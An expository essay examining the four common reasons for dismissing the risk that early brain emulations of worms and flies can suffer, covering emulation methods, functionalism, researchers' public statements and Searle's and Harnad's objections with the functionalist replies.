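# Dismissals of suffering risk in early brain emulations

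## Brain emulation, sentience and functionalism

Brain emulation is the attempt to copy a nervous system into software, so that the program does what the animal's brain does through the same internal processes. Researchers have built early models of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, whose brain has more than 125,000. They have also modelled parts of the mouse brain, and some hope to emulate the human brain eventually.

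A brain emulation that works well enough to replace an animal in an experiment might also be able to suffer. Researchers in the field and its defenders have given four main reasons for setting that worry aside: a simulation is not the real thing, worms and flies do not feel, early models are too crude, and the problem is decades away. Judging these reasons takes a little neuroscience and philosophy of mind, mostly because people use the words "simulation", "emulation", "pain" and "function" in different senses.

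### How researchers build an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides brain emulation into three stages. In the first, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal, using electrodes or fluorescent molecules that brighten when a cell is active. Sometimes they also switch chosen neurons on or off with light to see what else changes. They later use these recordings to tune and test the model.

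A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Making one destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map shows which neuron connects to which, and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. It shows very little chemistry, because electron microscopy picks up almost nothing about receptor types or ion channels, which help determine how strongly one cell affects another.

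In the last stage, modellers give every neuron on the map an equation and run all the equations together. They adjust the model until its activity matches any recordings they have from the animal. Without recordings, they must infer the missing values from structure, which leaves much undetermined. They can also connect the model to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

One of the simplest equations in use describes the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a model neuron that sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires at a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it for 127,400 neurons of the fly brain:

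dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts (mV), and T is a time constant of 20 milliseconds that sets how fast charge leaks away. The term g is the input still arriving from other neurons. When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two cells, or falls by that much if the upstream neuron is inhibitory, and then decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and v returns to −52 mV.

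Suppose a neuron is at rest and an excitatory neuron with 100 synapses onto it fires once. Then g jumps from 0 to 27.5 mV, and v starts to rise at 27.5 / 20, or about 1.4 mV per millisecond. A program that advances in one-millisecond steps puts the voltage at about −50.6 mV after the first step. By then g has shrunk to about 22 mV, so the next rise is smaller. In the exact solution, the voltage peaks near −47.7 mV after about nine milliseconds, which is too low to make the neuron fire, and then leaks back towards rest. Two such inputs at the same moment would make it fire, since reaching the threshold takes simultaneous input from about 162 synapses.

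All 127,400 neurons obey this equation with the same constants. They differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit.

### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, distinguishes simulation from emulation in a way the field still uses. A simulation is a model that reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction but define emulation more tightly, as matching the target's outputs *by implementing* the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

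One example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

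Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. A system has a state x, which changes by a rule f that takes in the current input I:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

A system's output depends on its state. A second system simulates the first if, given the same inputs and a matching starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, its rule is identical to the first system's rule when their states are matched one-to-one.

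The requirement that an emulation have the "same internal causal dynamics" as a brain is a functional criterion. It concerns which states a system can be in, what moves it from one to another, and what it outputs, and doesn't mention cells, membranes or carbon. Anyone who calls a model an emulation is therefore making a substantial claim, that the model shares the brain's functional organisation at some level of detail, though this may be false of a given model.

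Whether a model counts as an emulation also depends on the level of detail chosen. A model could be an emulation at the level of neurons firing and fall well short of one at the level of proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a model can qualify as an emulation and still have low fidelity, meaning that its internal activity and behaviour do not closely match the animal's. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) sets a demanding standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation, which includes a verified wiring diagram, neurons with several compartments, interacting chemical modulators and a virtual body. Schons regards no existing brain model as fully accurate.

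People who call something "just a simulation" usually mean any computer model, including emulations. The technical distinction between simulation and emulation does not support this dismissal and, if anything, weakens it, because an emulation has to preserve internal causes that a simulation may ignore.

### Sentience, suffering and nociception

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, or in Jonathan Birch's words, a "capacity to have valenced experiences" (quoted in Tague's 2024 review of Birch's book, both titled *The Edge of Sentience*). As Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, the word can also be a synonym for consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to be a given system. In the narrower sense, a creature that saw colours but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious without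 being sentient.

Suffering is experience that feels bad to the one who has it. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, and it can occur without felt pain. For example, a person with a severed spinal cord may pull a foot away from a pinprick without feeling it.

When Shiu and colleagues activated the bitter-sensing neurons in their model of the fly brain along with the sugar-sensing ones, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube) fired less. Bitter tastes suppress feeding in real flies too, so the model has an aversive response. We can't tell from firing rates alone whether anything about that response is unpleasant, because that depends on what unpleasantness is.

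### Functionalism and grain

Functionalism is the view that a state is a pain, a belief or a desire because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example, in which pain might be the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and (unless a stronger desire prevents it) wincing or moaning. On this account, anything with a state in that role is in pain, whatever it is made of. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different physical states can play the same mental role.

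Functionalism differs from behaviourism, which looks only at behaviour and dispositions to behave. A stoic in agony may show nothing, and a good actor can wince without pain. Since functionalists care about inner states, matching behaviour is weak evidence of sentience, and matching inner causes is much better. Shores (2011) misses this in *Misbehaving Machines* when describing the brain and its emulation as black boxes whose inputs and outputs are all that matter. This description is close to the roadmap's definition of a simulation.

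Emulation most closely fits the early version of functionalism associated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which treats a mind as a table of instructions. For example, if the system is in state S₁ and receives input I₁, it moves to state S₂ and produces output O₁. The roadmap's rule f and its rule for outputs likewise determine the system's next state and output. If Putnam's early view were right, and modellers had copied the right table, the emulation would by definition have the animal's mental states, including any pain. Most functionalists have since abandoned this version, partly because such a table describes only a system's total state, whereas a creature can be hungry, frightened and in pain at once.

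Computational functionalism is the stronger claim that carrying out the right computation is enough for a mental state, whatever the hardware. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, complain that people constantly confuse it with functionalism. A functionalist can think that the role of pain includes changing hormone levels and regulating a living body, which is more than processing data. On their analysis, computational functionalism requires that the relevant dynamics of the brain are computable, that real hardware can run the computation, and that running it preserves whatever organisation the mental state depends on. As Campero and colleagues note, even someone who accepts that the mind is computational may doubt that digital machines can have mental states, for instance because they think the computation has to be analogue. Opponents go further.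 In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth defends the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

Grain is the level of detail at which a functional organisation must be copied for the mental state to be copied. For example, one copy of a fly brain might reproduce only when each neuron fires and which others it drives, while a second copy also tracks molecules, including ion channels, transmitters and the peptides that spread between cells. If an injury releases a peptide that alters the fly's responses for ten minutes, the molecular copy has a state corresponding to this, but the firing-only copy has none unless the modeller has added a substitute. Both copies could be in distress if distress consists in patterns of firing, but only the molecular copy could be if distress consists partly in the slow chemical state. A functionalist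 can take either position, because a peptide's influence on a circuit is also a function.

Chandaria and colleagues make the idea more exact using coarse-graining, a concept from physics that means grouping detailed states that count as the same for some purpose. A theory's critical level is the coarsest description that still keeps everything consciousness depends on. Two systems that look identical at a coarser level may differ in experience, while the extra detail at a finer level makes no difference to it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) similarly concludes that whether consciousness requires the underlying chemistry depends on the level at which the relevant property exists.

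The roadmap treats the level of detail an emulation needs as an engineering problem. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of emulation, from high-level modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was levels 4 to 6, which run from networks of spiking neurons to models that include the concentrations of transmitters and other chemicals. Sandberg and Bostrom also assume "scale separation", meaning that below some level, fine detail stops affecting the larger dynamics and modellers can leave it out. This is a sensible way to decide what a model needs to behave correctly, but applying the same cut-off to feeling requires a further assumption.

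Functionalism does not settle which functions suffice for suffering. In the encyclopedia's example, pain produces a belief and some anxiety as well as a wince. If the belief is necessary, a worm probably can't suffer. But if an inner state that is caused by injury and drives avoidance is enough, worms can suffer, and so can some fairly simple robots. Scientific theories of consciousness also differ on which functions are necessary. Some require that information be broadcast widely across the brain, some require feedback loops between its areas, and some require that a system represent its own states. Most of these theories are about consciousness in general, so they leave open what makes an experience feel bad.

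When Chandaria and colleagues applied their scoring method to current language models, the credence in consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which level they assumed to be critical and how they read the evidence. They present these numbers to show how sensitive the result is to assumptions, not as an estimate. Accepting functionalism is therefore only a first step in judging whether a particular model is conscious.

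### What emulation advocates assume

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap ranks possible achievements on a scale that starts with a parts list of the brain and passes through emulations that behave like a typical member of the species or like one particular individual. Near the top is "mind emulation", which produces the same kind of subjective experience as the original brain would have had. This is the only level at which they say that success assumes multiple realizability. They write that everything up to an emulation that can do a human job seems to need no strong metaphysical assumptions. They leave the levels that involve experience and personal identity largely unexamined, though they add that sufficient apparent success would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability.

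Bostrom and Shulman (2023) go much further in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, though they offer their propositions "very tentatively", as ones that seem plausible to them. The first is that the substrate-independence thesis "is true", meaning that a system that implements the right computational structures and processes can have conscious experiences, and that silicon could in principle serve as well as neurons. They add that sufficiently high-fidelity emulations of human brains would be conscious and could count as survival for the person emulated.

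Bostrom's earlier argument in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* needs only the weaker assumption that a computer would have experiences if it replicated the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, "such as on the level of individual synapses". Connectome-based models are at least intended to reach that level of detail, although a map of synapses does not yet replicate the processes that run through them.

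None of this implies that an emulated fly suffers. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity, and their examples of animals that are more likely than not conscious are dogs, pigs, monkeys and crows. But anyone who accepts substrate independence for people cannot dismiss the possibility that an emulated fly suffers just because it is software, and would need a reason based on facts about flies or about the model.

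Those who hope to upload people need the emulation to be conscious, because otherwise the person would not survive. Shores traces this hope to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who identified a person with the pattern and process in the head and body and called the rest "mere jelly". If someone with this hope says that a simulated animal cannot feel simply because it is simulated, they imply that an uploaded person could not feel either, which undermines their own case for uploading.

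Researchers who want brain models as tools, by contrast, don't have to accept functionalism. Shiu and colleagues present their fly model as a means of studying how sensory signals become movements, and it serves that purpose if its predictions hold in real flies. Zanichelli and colleagues list basic insight and faster testing of neurological and psychiatric treatments among the motives for emulation, and leave consciousness out of their survey. Researchers with these aims can believe that only living tissue feels without contradicting their work. Pointing out what functionalism implies will not persuade someone who never accepted it, so the argument with tool-builders has to be about whether functionalism is true.

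The two motives can still lead a project in the same direction. Schons hopes that emulations will help researchers decide which neurons or brain areas to target in mental health treatment, and might even reveal which firing patterns make for a life of misery or bliss. A model good enough for this must contain something that functions as misery does in the animal. If functionalism is true at that model's level of detail, improving the model as a research tool also brings it closer to suffering.

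### Four questions in order

Each of the four dismissals addresses a different question, and the questions depend on one another. A well-supported "no" to any of the first three questions is enough to dismiss the risk of suffering in a given model, but doubt alone is not.

1. **Can any software feel?** If not, the details of the animal and the model are irrelevant. This is where computational functionalism matters most.
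2. **Does the copied animal feel?** If a worm has no experiences, even a perfect copy of a worm gives no reason to expect any.
3. **Does this model keep what matters?** A fly might suffer while a model of its brain leaves out the functions, or the grain, on which its suffering depends.
4. **When will a model that does keep it exist?** The answer determines how long researchers have to prepare, and it cannot show that such a model would feel nothing.

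## What emulation researchers have said about suffering in their models

A dismissal is easier to check when the reader knows which of the four reasons the speaker is giving, and whether the speaker works on brain models or only comments on them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The statements relevant to suffering come from a handful of these people and their critics. Some deny that the models feel anything, some postpone the question until better models exist, and some don't address it. One chief executive thinks his company's model is already conscious.

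Most of these researchers discuss consciousness, but few mention suffering. Anyone who denies that a model is conscious also denies that it suffers, but a researcher can call a model conscious without implying that it suffers.

### Denials

The bluntest denial comes from the mailing list of OpenWorm, an open-source project to model *C. elegans* in software. On 8 August 2016, the subscriber aldenc... asked in *Is the OpenWorm conscious?* whether the simulated worm was conscious and could make decisions on its own. Three days later, Vardaan Bhat answered that it still ran on an "input-output" mechanism like any other program, and was "not a sentient being, but simply a program". In May 2017, aldenc... asked whether a sentient worm was impossible or whether making one raised an ethical concern, but nobody on the thread replied.

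Bhat's answer isn't necessarily OpenWorm's position. Bhat signed it with a name but no role in the project, so the thread doesn't show whether Bhat was a contributor or only a subscriber. The answer also combines two different reasons. If being "simply a program" rules out feeling, it does so for any software, however detailed. "Input-output mechanism" could be an objection to this particular worm model that might not apply to a better one.

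The Swiss university EPFL launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to reconstruct and simulate the rodent brain. In the project's *FAQ*, an undated text from 2022 or later, the staff discuss whether a digital model of the human brain would be conscious. They say that nobody knows what consciousness requires. If every atomic interaction in the brain matters, they expect simulating it to be out of reach for "decades, if not centuries". If the basic interactions between neurons are enough, they say modellers could begin to see something that looks like consciousness, but they add that "simulating consciousness is not the same as consciousness itself".

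The delay of decades or centuries applies only if atoms matter, while the last remark is supposed to hold even if they don't. The staff give no argument for that remark, and it fits badly with their opening admission that nobody knows what consciousness requires. If that is so, nobody can rule out that a simulation is conscious.

The project's founder, Henry Markram, had earlier taken a different position. In *The Man Who Builds Brains* (Kushner, 2010), he said, "I don't think that Blue Brain is conscious at this point". The model then represented a single column of neocortex from a two-week-old rat. It had begun to show gamma oscillations, rhythmic activity at 40 to 80 hertz, which nobody had programmed in. Markram pointed out that a famous theory treats these oscillations as the basis of consciousness, but he didn't explain why he thought the model wasn't conscious despite showing them.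 He did say that he regarded consciousness as emergent, like flight in a machine that takes off once it runs fast enough, and that the project might reveal how much detail consciousness requires.

Markram holds that a simulation can be conscious once it is detailed enough, so his denial rested on how crude the model was. The later FAQ's denial applies to any simulation, however detailed. Anyone who cites "Blue Brain" to dismiss the risk needs to specify which denial they mean, because a more detailed model would weaken Markram's but not the FAQ's.

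The most recent denial is from September 2026. The Janelia research campus had recently released a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, and people online soon connected it to video games. One Reddit user suggested that they were torturing a virtual fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) answered that "virtual fly brains are not conscious" and that nobody had uploaded a fly.

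Mineault follows this absolute-sounding statement with technical points about the models available at the time. The developer of one game-playing fly had overtrained it on a single music track, and it made little use of what it saw. In other demonstrations, a flexible program that the developers had trained on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior. The connectome also leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse. These are good reasons to doubt that the demonstrations reproduce what happens in a fly's brain. They support the claim that the models are "not conscious yet", but they would be weaker evidence as the models improved.

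The best-known versions of the argument that a simulation cannot feel come from outside emulation research. Wright reports in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* that the neuroscientist Karl Friston called it "a category error" to infer experience from the simulation of a conscious system. Wright also cites Anil Seth's analogy that a simulated rainstorm does not make the computer wet. Friston and Seth were criticising the hope of uploading minds.

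None of the denials above rests on the claim that worms or flies feel nothing. The closest is a phrase in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), by the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation. It lists what matters in an upload besides control of a body: thoughts, memory, emotional valence "and in mammals and certainly humans, conscious perception and experience". This suggests that conscious experience becomes a concern with mammals, but it does not deny it to flies. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, the journalist expects little worry about the status of a software worm or insect, because laboratory rules place few restrictions on work with invertebrates. That is a point about regulation, and no emulation researcher makes it in the article. People in the field may mostly assume that worms and flies feel nothing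 without saying so. A team that relies on this claim will have to support it with evidence about animals, because there are hardly any named emulation researchers it can cite in favor of it.

### Postponements

Around 2015, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, told Ars Technica that he was "not worried about any simulation right now" but thought this would change "in a few years". He was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

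In the same interview, Sandberg said he thought people might scan and simulate entire brains in "a few decades", so he expected the ethical problem to begin long before the engineering was complete. More than ten years have passed since then. Someone who quotes only the first half of his remark to reassure people about a model built in 2026 is applying it beyond the period he had in mind.

Sandberg also described what would count as evidence that a software animal was not conscious. In the simple case, if the model's internal electrical activity looked nothing like the real animal's, he would conclude that it was probably not conscious. He would conclude the same if the activity resembled an epileptic seizure, though he thought that this came closer to something worrying. A team can check for both by comparing the model's activity with recordings, so a team that postpones the question of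 suffering on these grounds can decide what evidence would reopen it, as well as setting a date.

Sandberg did not think that a low neuron count settles whether a simulation could suffer. Elsewhere he has said that he worries about CyberChild, a simulated infant by the scientist Rodney Cotterill, which had only 21 neurons in each brain region. The regions formed a fairly complex network, and Sandberg thought that this made CyberChild in a sense more meaningful as an organism than Spaun, a problem-solving model with 2.5 million neurons and almost no body. His worry about CyberChild is hard to reconcile with his having no worries about any simulation, unless he meant the remark loosely.

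He also did not treat postponement as a reason to do nothing. The publisher's announcement of his 2014 paper on the subject, *Can software suffer?*, quotes him on the need for modellers "to safeguard against software suffering". He told Ars Technica that they might do this with virtual painkillers, by leaving out the signals that correspond to pain.

Markram's later answers were vaguer. By then he was leading the Human Brain Project, a European programme launched in 2013 to simulate the human brain. According to The McGill Daily's *Simulating the human brain*, the neuroscientist Albert Gjedde asked him at a conference in Montreal whether he would be allowed to turn off a simulated brain that became conscious. Markram accepted that the question was a real one but left it to colleagues, replying that the rights of a future simulation were "a topic in the ethics part" of the project.

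At the same conference, Markram and Alan Evans, who co-led the making of a detailed three-dimensional map of a human brain, answered a question about the Singularity, the predicted moment when technology surpasses human ability. Markram said that simulations would for now remain simpler than biology "by a factor of billions", and that technology would capture all the brain's detail "in 100 years". Evans agreed that a system matching the human brain "at the level of consciousness" was a long way off. Their estimates are about human brains, or about copying every biological detail, so they don't necessarily apply to rats, whose brain tissue Markram's team had been simulating for years.

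### Silence

The workshop behind the 2008 roadmap took place in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, the participants avoided theory of mind, identity and ethics, although some of them could have discussed these topics. The philosopher Toby Ord attended, as did Robin Hanson, Kenneth Hayworth and Randal Koene, who have all since written about what emulation could mean for people.

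Eighteen years later Zanichelli and colleagues made a similar choice. In their preface, dated September 2025, they call their survey primarily technical and say it does not examine ethical and social considerations or questions about consciousness. The co-authors include Philip Shiu, who led the work on the fly model described earlier, and Anton Arkhipov, who models the mouse cortex. The experts they thank include Sandberg, Hayworth, Mineault and Michael Andregg, who all had some interest in the question.

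The engineers openly limited the scope of their technical survey, which was reasonable. The omission is not a dismissal, so nobody can cite the survey as expert support for one. The survey calls for standard criteria for judging emulations and proposes tests of activity, behaviour and responses to controlled disturbances. The omission still has a drawback, because a field that adopted only those tests could measure its progress very carefully without anyone having to ask when a model becomes a welfare concern.

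Hayworth's and Koene's views on suffering in emulations are harder to determine. Hayworth argues in *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010) that preserving a brain and later uploading the mind is "a cure for death". Hayworth therefore can't consistently hold that a simulation never feels, but the argument leaves open whether a worm feels, or how soon a model might.

Randal Koene founded Carboncopies (MIRI, *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation*, 2014). In *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) see no fundamental obstacle to a simulation that behaves "indistinguishably from the biological original". This claim is about behaviour and leaves open whether the simulation would have experiences. Koene has also discussed the ethics of emulation, in an interview with Danaylov (*Randal Koene on the Ethics of Mind Uploading*, 2012).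 None of this shows that Linssen or Koene dismisses suffering risk on any of the four grounds.

### Claims that emulations can feel

Hanson, an economist who wrote *The Age of Em*, a book about a future society of emulated people, rejects the first ground. In a June 2016 comment on Econlib, he mocked the idea that only creatures made of many atoms with exactly eight protons (that is, oxygen) can be conscious or matter morally, calling it a "bizarrely numerological moral theory". In a review on the same site that month, the economist Bryan Caplan complained that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". Hanson plainly takes a side in his comment, which partly supports Caplan's complaint.

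In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, Hanson says that a good emulation of a person could argue as well as the original that it is conscious and deserves moral consideration. This view offers less protection to early emulations than to later ones, because a worm or a fly can't make that argument, whether it is alive or emulated.

Andregg, the chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, has gone further than anyone else on this question. On 8 March 2026 he announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) that Eon had connected a model of the fly brain to a simulated body, and he called the result "a real uploaded animal". At that point he was agnostic about its experience. He wrote that nobody knew what it was like, but that "we take the possibility seriously", and that people who build this technology have to care about the beings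 they create.

He soon became more definite. When a reporter from The Verge asked whether he stood by the announcement, Andregg said that he and Eon's academic collaborators considered the fly "conscious in a limited sense", and added that it could smell, see and taste. The reporter's article, *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), does not identify the collaborators, so it would be wrong to attribute the claim to Shiu or to other scientists whose work Eon used.

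The reason he gives is weak. "It can smell" might mean that virtual odours change the activity of the model's smell neurons, which is true of many devices that nobody considers conscious, or that the model has an experience of smelling, which is the claim in question. Even the first reading is doubtful for sight. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days after the announcement, calls the activity in the visual neurons "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on what the fly does. Seeing, smelling and tasting are also forms of perception, and Andregg did not say that anything feels good or bad to the fly.

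The published criticism hardly addresses the claim about consciousness. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning, told The Verge that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the full brain of the fly. Jonathan Birch objected to the phrase "uploaded animal" and preferred "whole-brain emulation". The reporter declined to discuss consciousness. The Carboncopies Foundation also discussed only fidelity, arguing that the simulated body was already programmed to walk and groom, so even a random signal might have produced fly-like behaviour. If the critics are right, the model is a poor copy of a fly, which removes much of the reason for thinking that it has a fly's experiences, but they did not draw that conclusion themselves.

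Anyone who believes a model is conscious should presumably have rules for how to treat it. Andregg said Eon was working to give the fly "a rich environment, not just a test box". Neither his announcement nor the team's technical post contains a welfare policy. Neither sets limits on unpleasant stimuli, gives conditions for stopping a run, or names anyone responsible for these decisions. The framework Eon says it is drafting is about fidelity.

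According to the technical post, the team can activate the neurons that respond to aversive bitter tastes, and could show the fly a dark, rapidly expanding shape like those that make real flies flee. These are ordinary experiments in fly research, and they are harmless if the model feels nothing. But if Andregg is right, they are among the first things a welfare policy should cover.

### The convenience of "just a simulation"

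Sandberg has suggested why modellers might come to think that a simulation cannot feel. People who build a model tend to believe that they know everything about it, but he points out that they still have to run it to find out what it does. Treating the simulation as morally unimportant also saves work and avoids conflict at planning meetings. Once people have decided that something doesn't matter, changing their minds is painful, which gives many of them a motive not to.

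This is psychologically plausible, but Sandberg offers it as an observation and doesn't support it with a survey of modellers. It fits the public record only loosely, because few people who build brain models have said outright that a simulation cannot feel. More of them have said nothing on the question, which could reflect a wish to avoid trouble or just the usual habit of keeping philosophy out of technical papers.

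A motive for holding a belief does not show that the belief is false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the belief that fires are dangerous, but that belief is still true. Likewise, if a simulation cannot feel, that remains true no matter how convenient it is for the people running it. Rejecting a belief because of the motive behind it is an example of the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by where it came from.

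When researchers have a convenient reason to believe that their models can't suffer, their belief can be weaker evidence that it's true. For example, an outsider might think there is a 10% chance that a certain model can suffer, and then hear its builder say that it can't. If a careful and impartial builder would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the outsider's estimate should fall to about 2.4%. If convenience would lead the builder to say it 80% of the time even when it was false, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a reassurance that people would give whether or not it was true provides almost no information.

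The discount applies to testimony, not to arguments. Anyone can check Mineault's point that a connectome omits the exact strength of synapses, and Mineault's motives don't affect whether it is true. But when a project team gives an assurance without an argument, an outsider has little except the team's judgement to go on.

Incentives can also push people towards claiming that an emulation is conscious or might suffer. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge that he understood why "strong framing and hype can matter for fundraising". A start-up that ultimately aims to sell uploading has an obvious interest in announcing that its fly is conscious, and a scholar who writes about the ethics of emulation has some interest in finding ethical problems with it. Andregg's claim that the fly is conscious therefore deserves as much scepticism as a modeller's denial.

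## Checking the claim that a simulation cannot feel

The claim that no software can feel is the broadest of the four because it covers every emulation run on a computer, including emulations of people.

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of this claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He pointed out that a simulated five-alarm fire burns nothing down and a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. He thought that people who expect a simulated mind to have real mental states confuse simulation with duplication, and he included pain among his examples.

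The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad applied the same idea to OpenWorm's simulated roundworm in an interview for Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter*. He said that a real waterfall is wet, while a simulated one is "just squiggles". On his view, a model worm that behaved exactly as if it were in pain would not feel any.

Written out, the argument is short:

1. A computer simulation of a physical process does not have that process's physical effects.
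2. Feeling is a physical effect of what brains do, much as wetness is a physical effect of water.
3. So a computer simulation of a brain does not feel, however accurate it is.

Functionalists accept the first premise but reject the second. The storm example doesn't support the second premise, because the two sides disagree about whether feeling is like wetness. In *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, Reichert says that Anil Seth's use of the analogy is a fair reminder of what simulations are, but not an argument on its own.

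Searle also argues from a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to match the symbols by shape and choose which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Critics reply that the whole system might understand even though the man doesn't. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

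Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, and it applies less neatly to suffering. It addresses intentionality, the property of being about something, and Searle says in a footnote that undirected anxiety and depression don't have this property. An animal's distress might not have it either. Searle says that pain is no harder or easier to simulate than thought, but he doesn't run the thought experiment for pain. That version would also be harder to run, because the man in the room can report that he doesn't understand Chinese, but his feeling no pain wouldn't show that the system feels none.

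Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, tries to explain why the second premise seems less obvious than it should. A synthetic plastic heart pumps real blood, while a computational heart pumps only symbols, and anyone can see the difference. The same goes for a simulated furnace or solar system. But only the one who has a feeling can detect it, so nobody else would notice if a simulated brain felt nothing.

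This explains how people could make such a mistake without finding out, but it doesn't show that they have, because a simulated brain that did feel would look the same from outside. In the body of the paper, Harnad mostly argues that feeling *might* be a physical property like movement, and that his opponents have not ruled this out. A project team that wants to dismiss the risk needs the stronger claim that feeling is such a property.

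### The functionalist reply

Functionalists answer that a simulation loses some properties of the original and keeps others.

1. Wetness depends on water. A simulated storm contains only numbers that represent water, so nothing gets wet.
2. Some things depend only on a pattern of causes. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, and you could use its answers in your tax return. A game of chess on a simulated board is still a game of chess.
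3. If pain is whatever state plays a certain causal role, pain belongs with addition and chess. A program that reproduced the role would reproduce the pain.
4. So the storm settles nothing until someone shows which group pain belongs to.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012), the philosopher David Chalmers calls properties in the second group organizational invariants, meaning that they survive any change that preserves the pattern of causes among a system's parts. He agrees with Harnad that flying and digestion are not organizational invariants. If surgeons gradually replaced a gut with metal parts that interacted in the same pattern, at some point it would stop digesting. Chalmers thinks that a mind would survive this kind of replacement.

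*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes a simpler but weaker argument from Tyler Bancroft, who reasons that brain cells obey the laws of physics, so computers can simulate them to any precision, and we must therefore consider the possibility that such simulations are conscious. Harnad accepts that computers can model almost anything, including brains. Waterfalls also obey the laws of physics, but a simulated waterfall isn't wet, so Bancroft's premises don't show whether a simulated brain would feel. They only support his conclusion that we should consider the possibility.

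Searle would object even to the calculator. In his view, when a computer prints "4", it means 4 only to the computer's users. If a computation exists only under someone's interpretation, it would be very odd for a feeling to depend on that computation, since a toothache hurts whether or not anyone interprets it. Chalmers avoids this problem because, on his account, a machine shares a brain's organisation only if it has physical parts whose states actually depend on one another in the same way as the brain's.

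Harnad objects that a computer has the wrong causal properties. A machine that simulates the solar system obeys the equations of electronics, and nothing in it exerts a planet's gravity. It represents the planets only in the way that x² + y² = r² represents a circle, without being round. But in a running emulation, unlike an equation on paper, a change in the number that represents one neuron changes the numbers for other neurons. On an ordinary computer, this influence passes through a processor that updates the numbers a few at a time. Whether that counts as the same pattern of causes depends on the theory of consciousness.

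### Dennett's and Lichtman's answers to Harnad

Harvard Political Review put Harnad's view to two people who disagreed with it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he and Harnad had argued about this for decades with "no progress". He thought behaviour was strong evidence of pain. For example, we believe some people are born unable to feel pain partly because they leave their hands on hot stoves. He concluded that a sufficiently complex model would not differ in any important way from the real animal.

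Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist who maps neural wiring, suggested that pain is one part of a wider pattern of avoiding harm. He asked himself whether an equation that behaved like an animal in pain would feel that pain. Laughing almost in disbelief, he said his gut told him yes, because behaving as if it hurts is "all we're doing".

Dennett's example works well for people, who have similar bodies and brains, but it is much weaker evidence about software. A games programmer can make a character snatch its hand from a stove with a few lines of code. Lichtman's answer seems to imply that this character also feels pain, which few functionalists would accept, because they care about the inner causes of behaviour. Both men also thought that microbes avoiding harm is analogous to humans avoiding pain. Anyone who uses behaviour as the test for pain will find it nearly everywhere, and will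 have trouble explaining why an emulated worm matters more than a bacterium.

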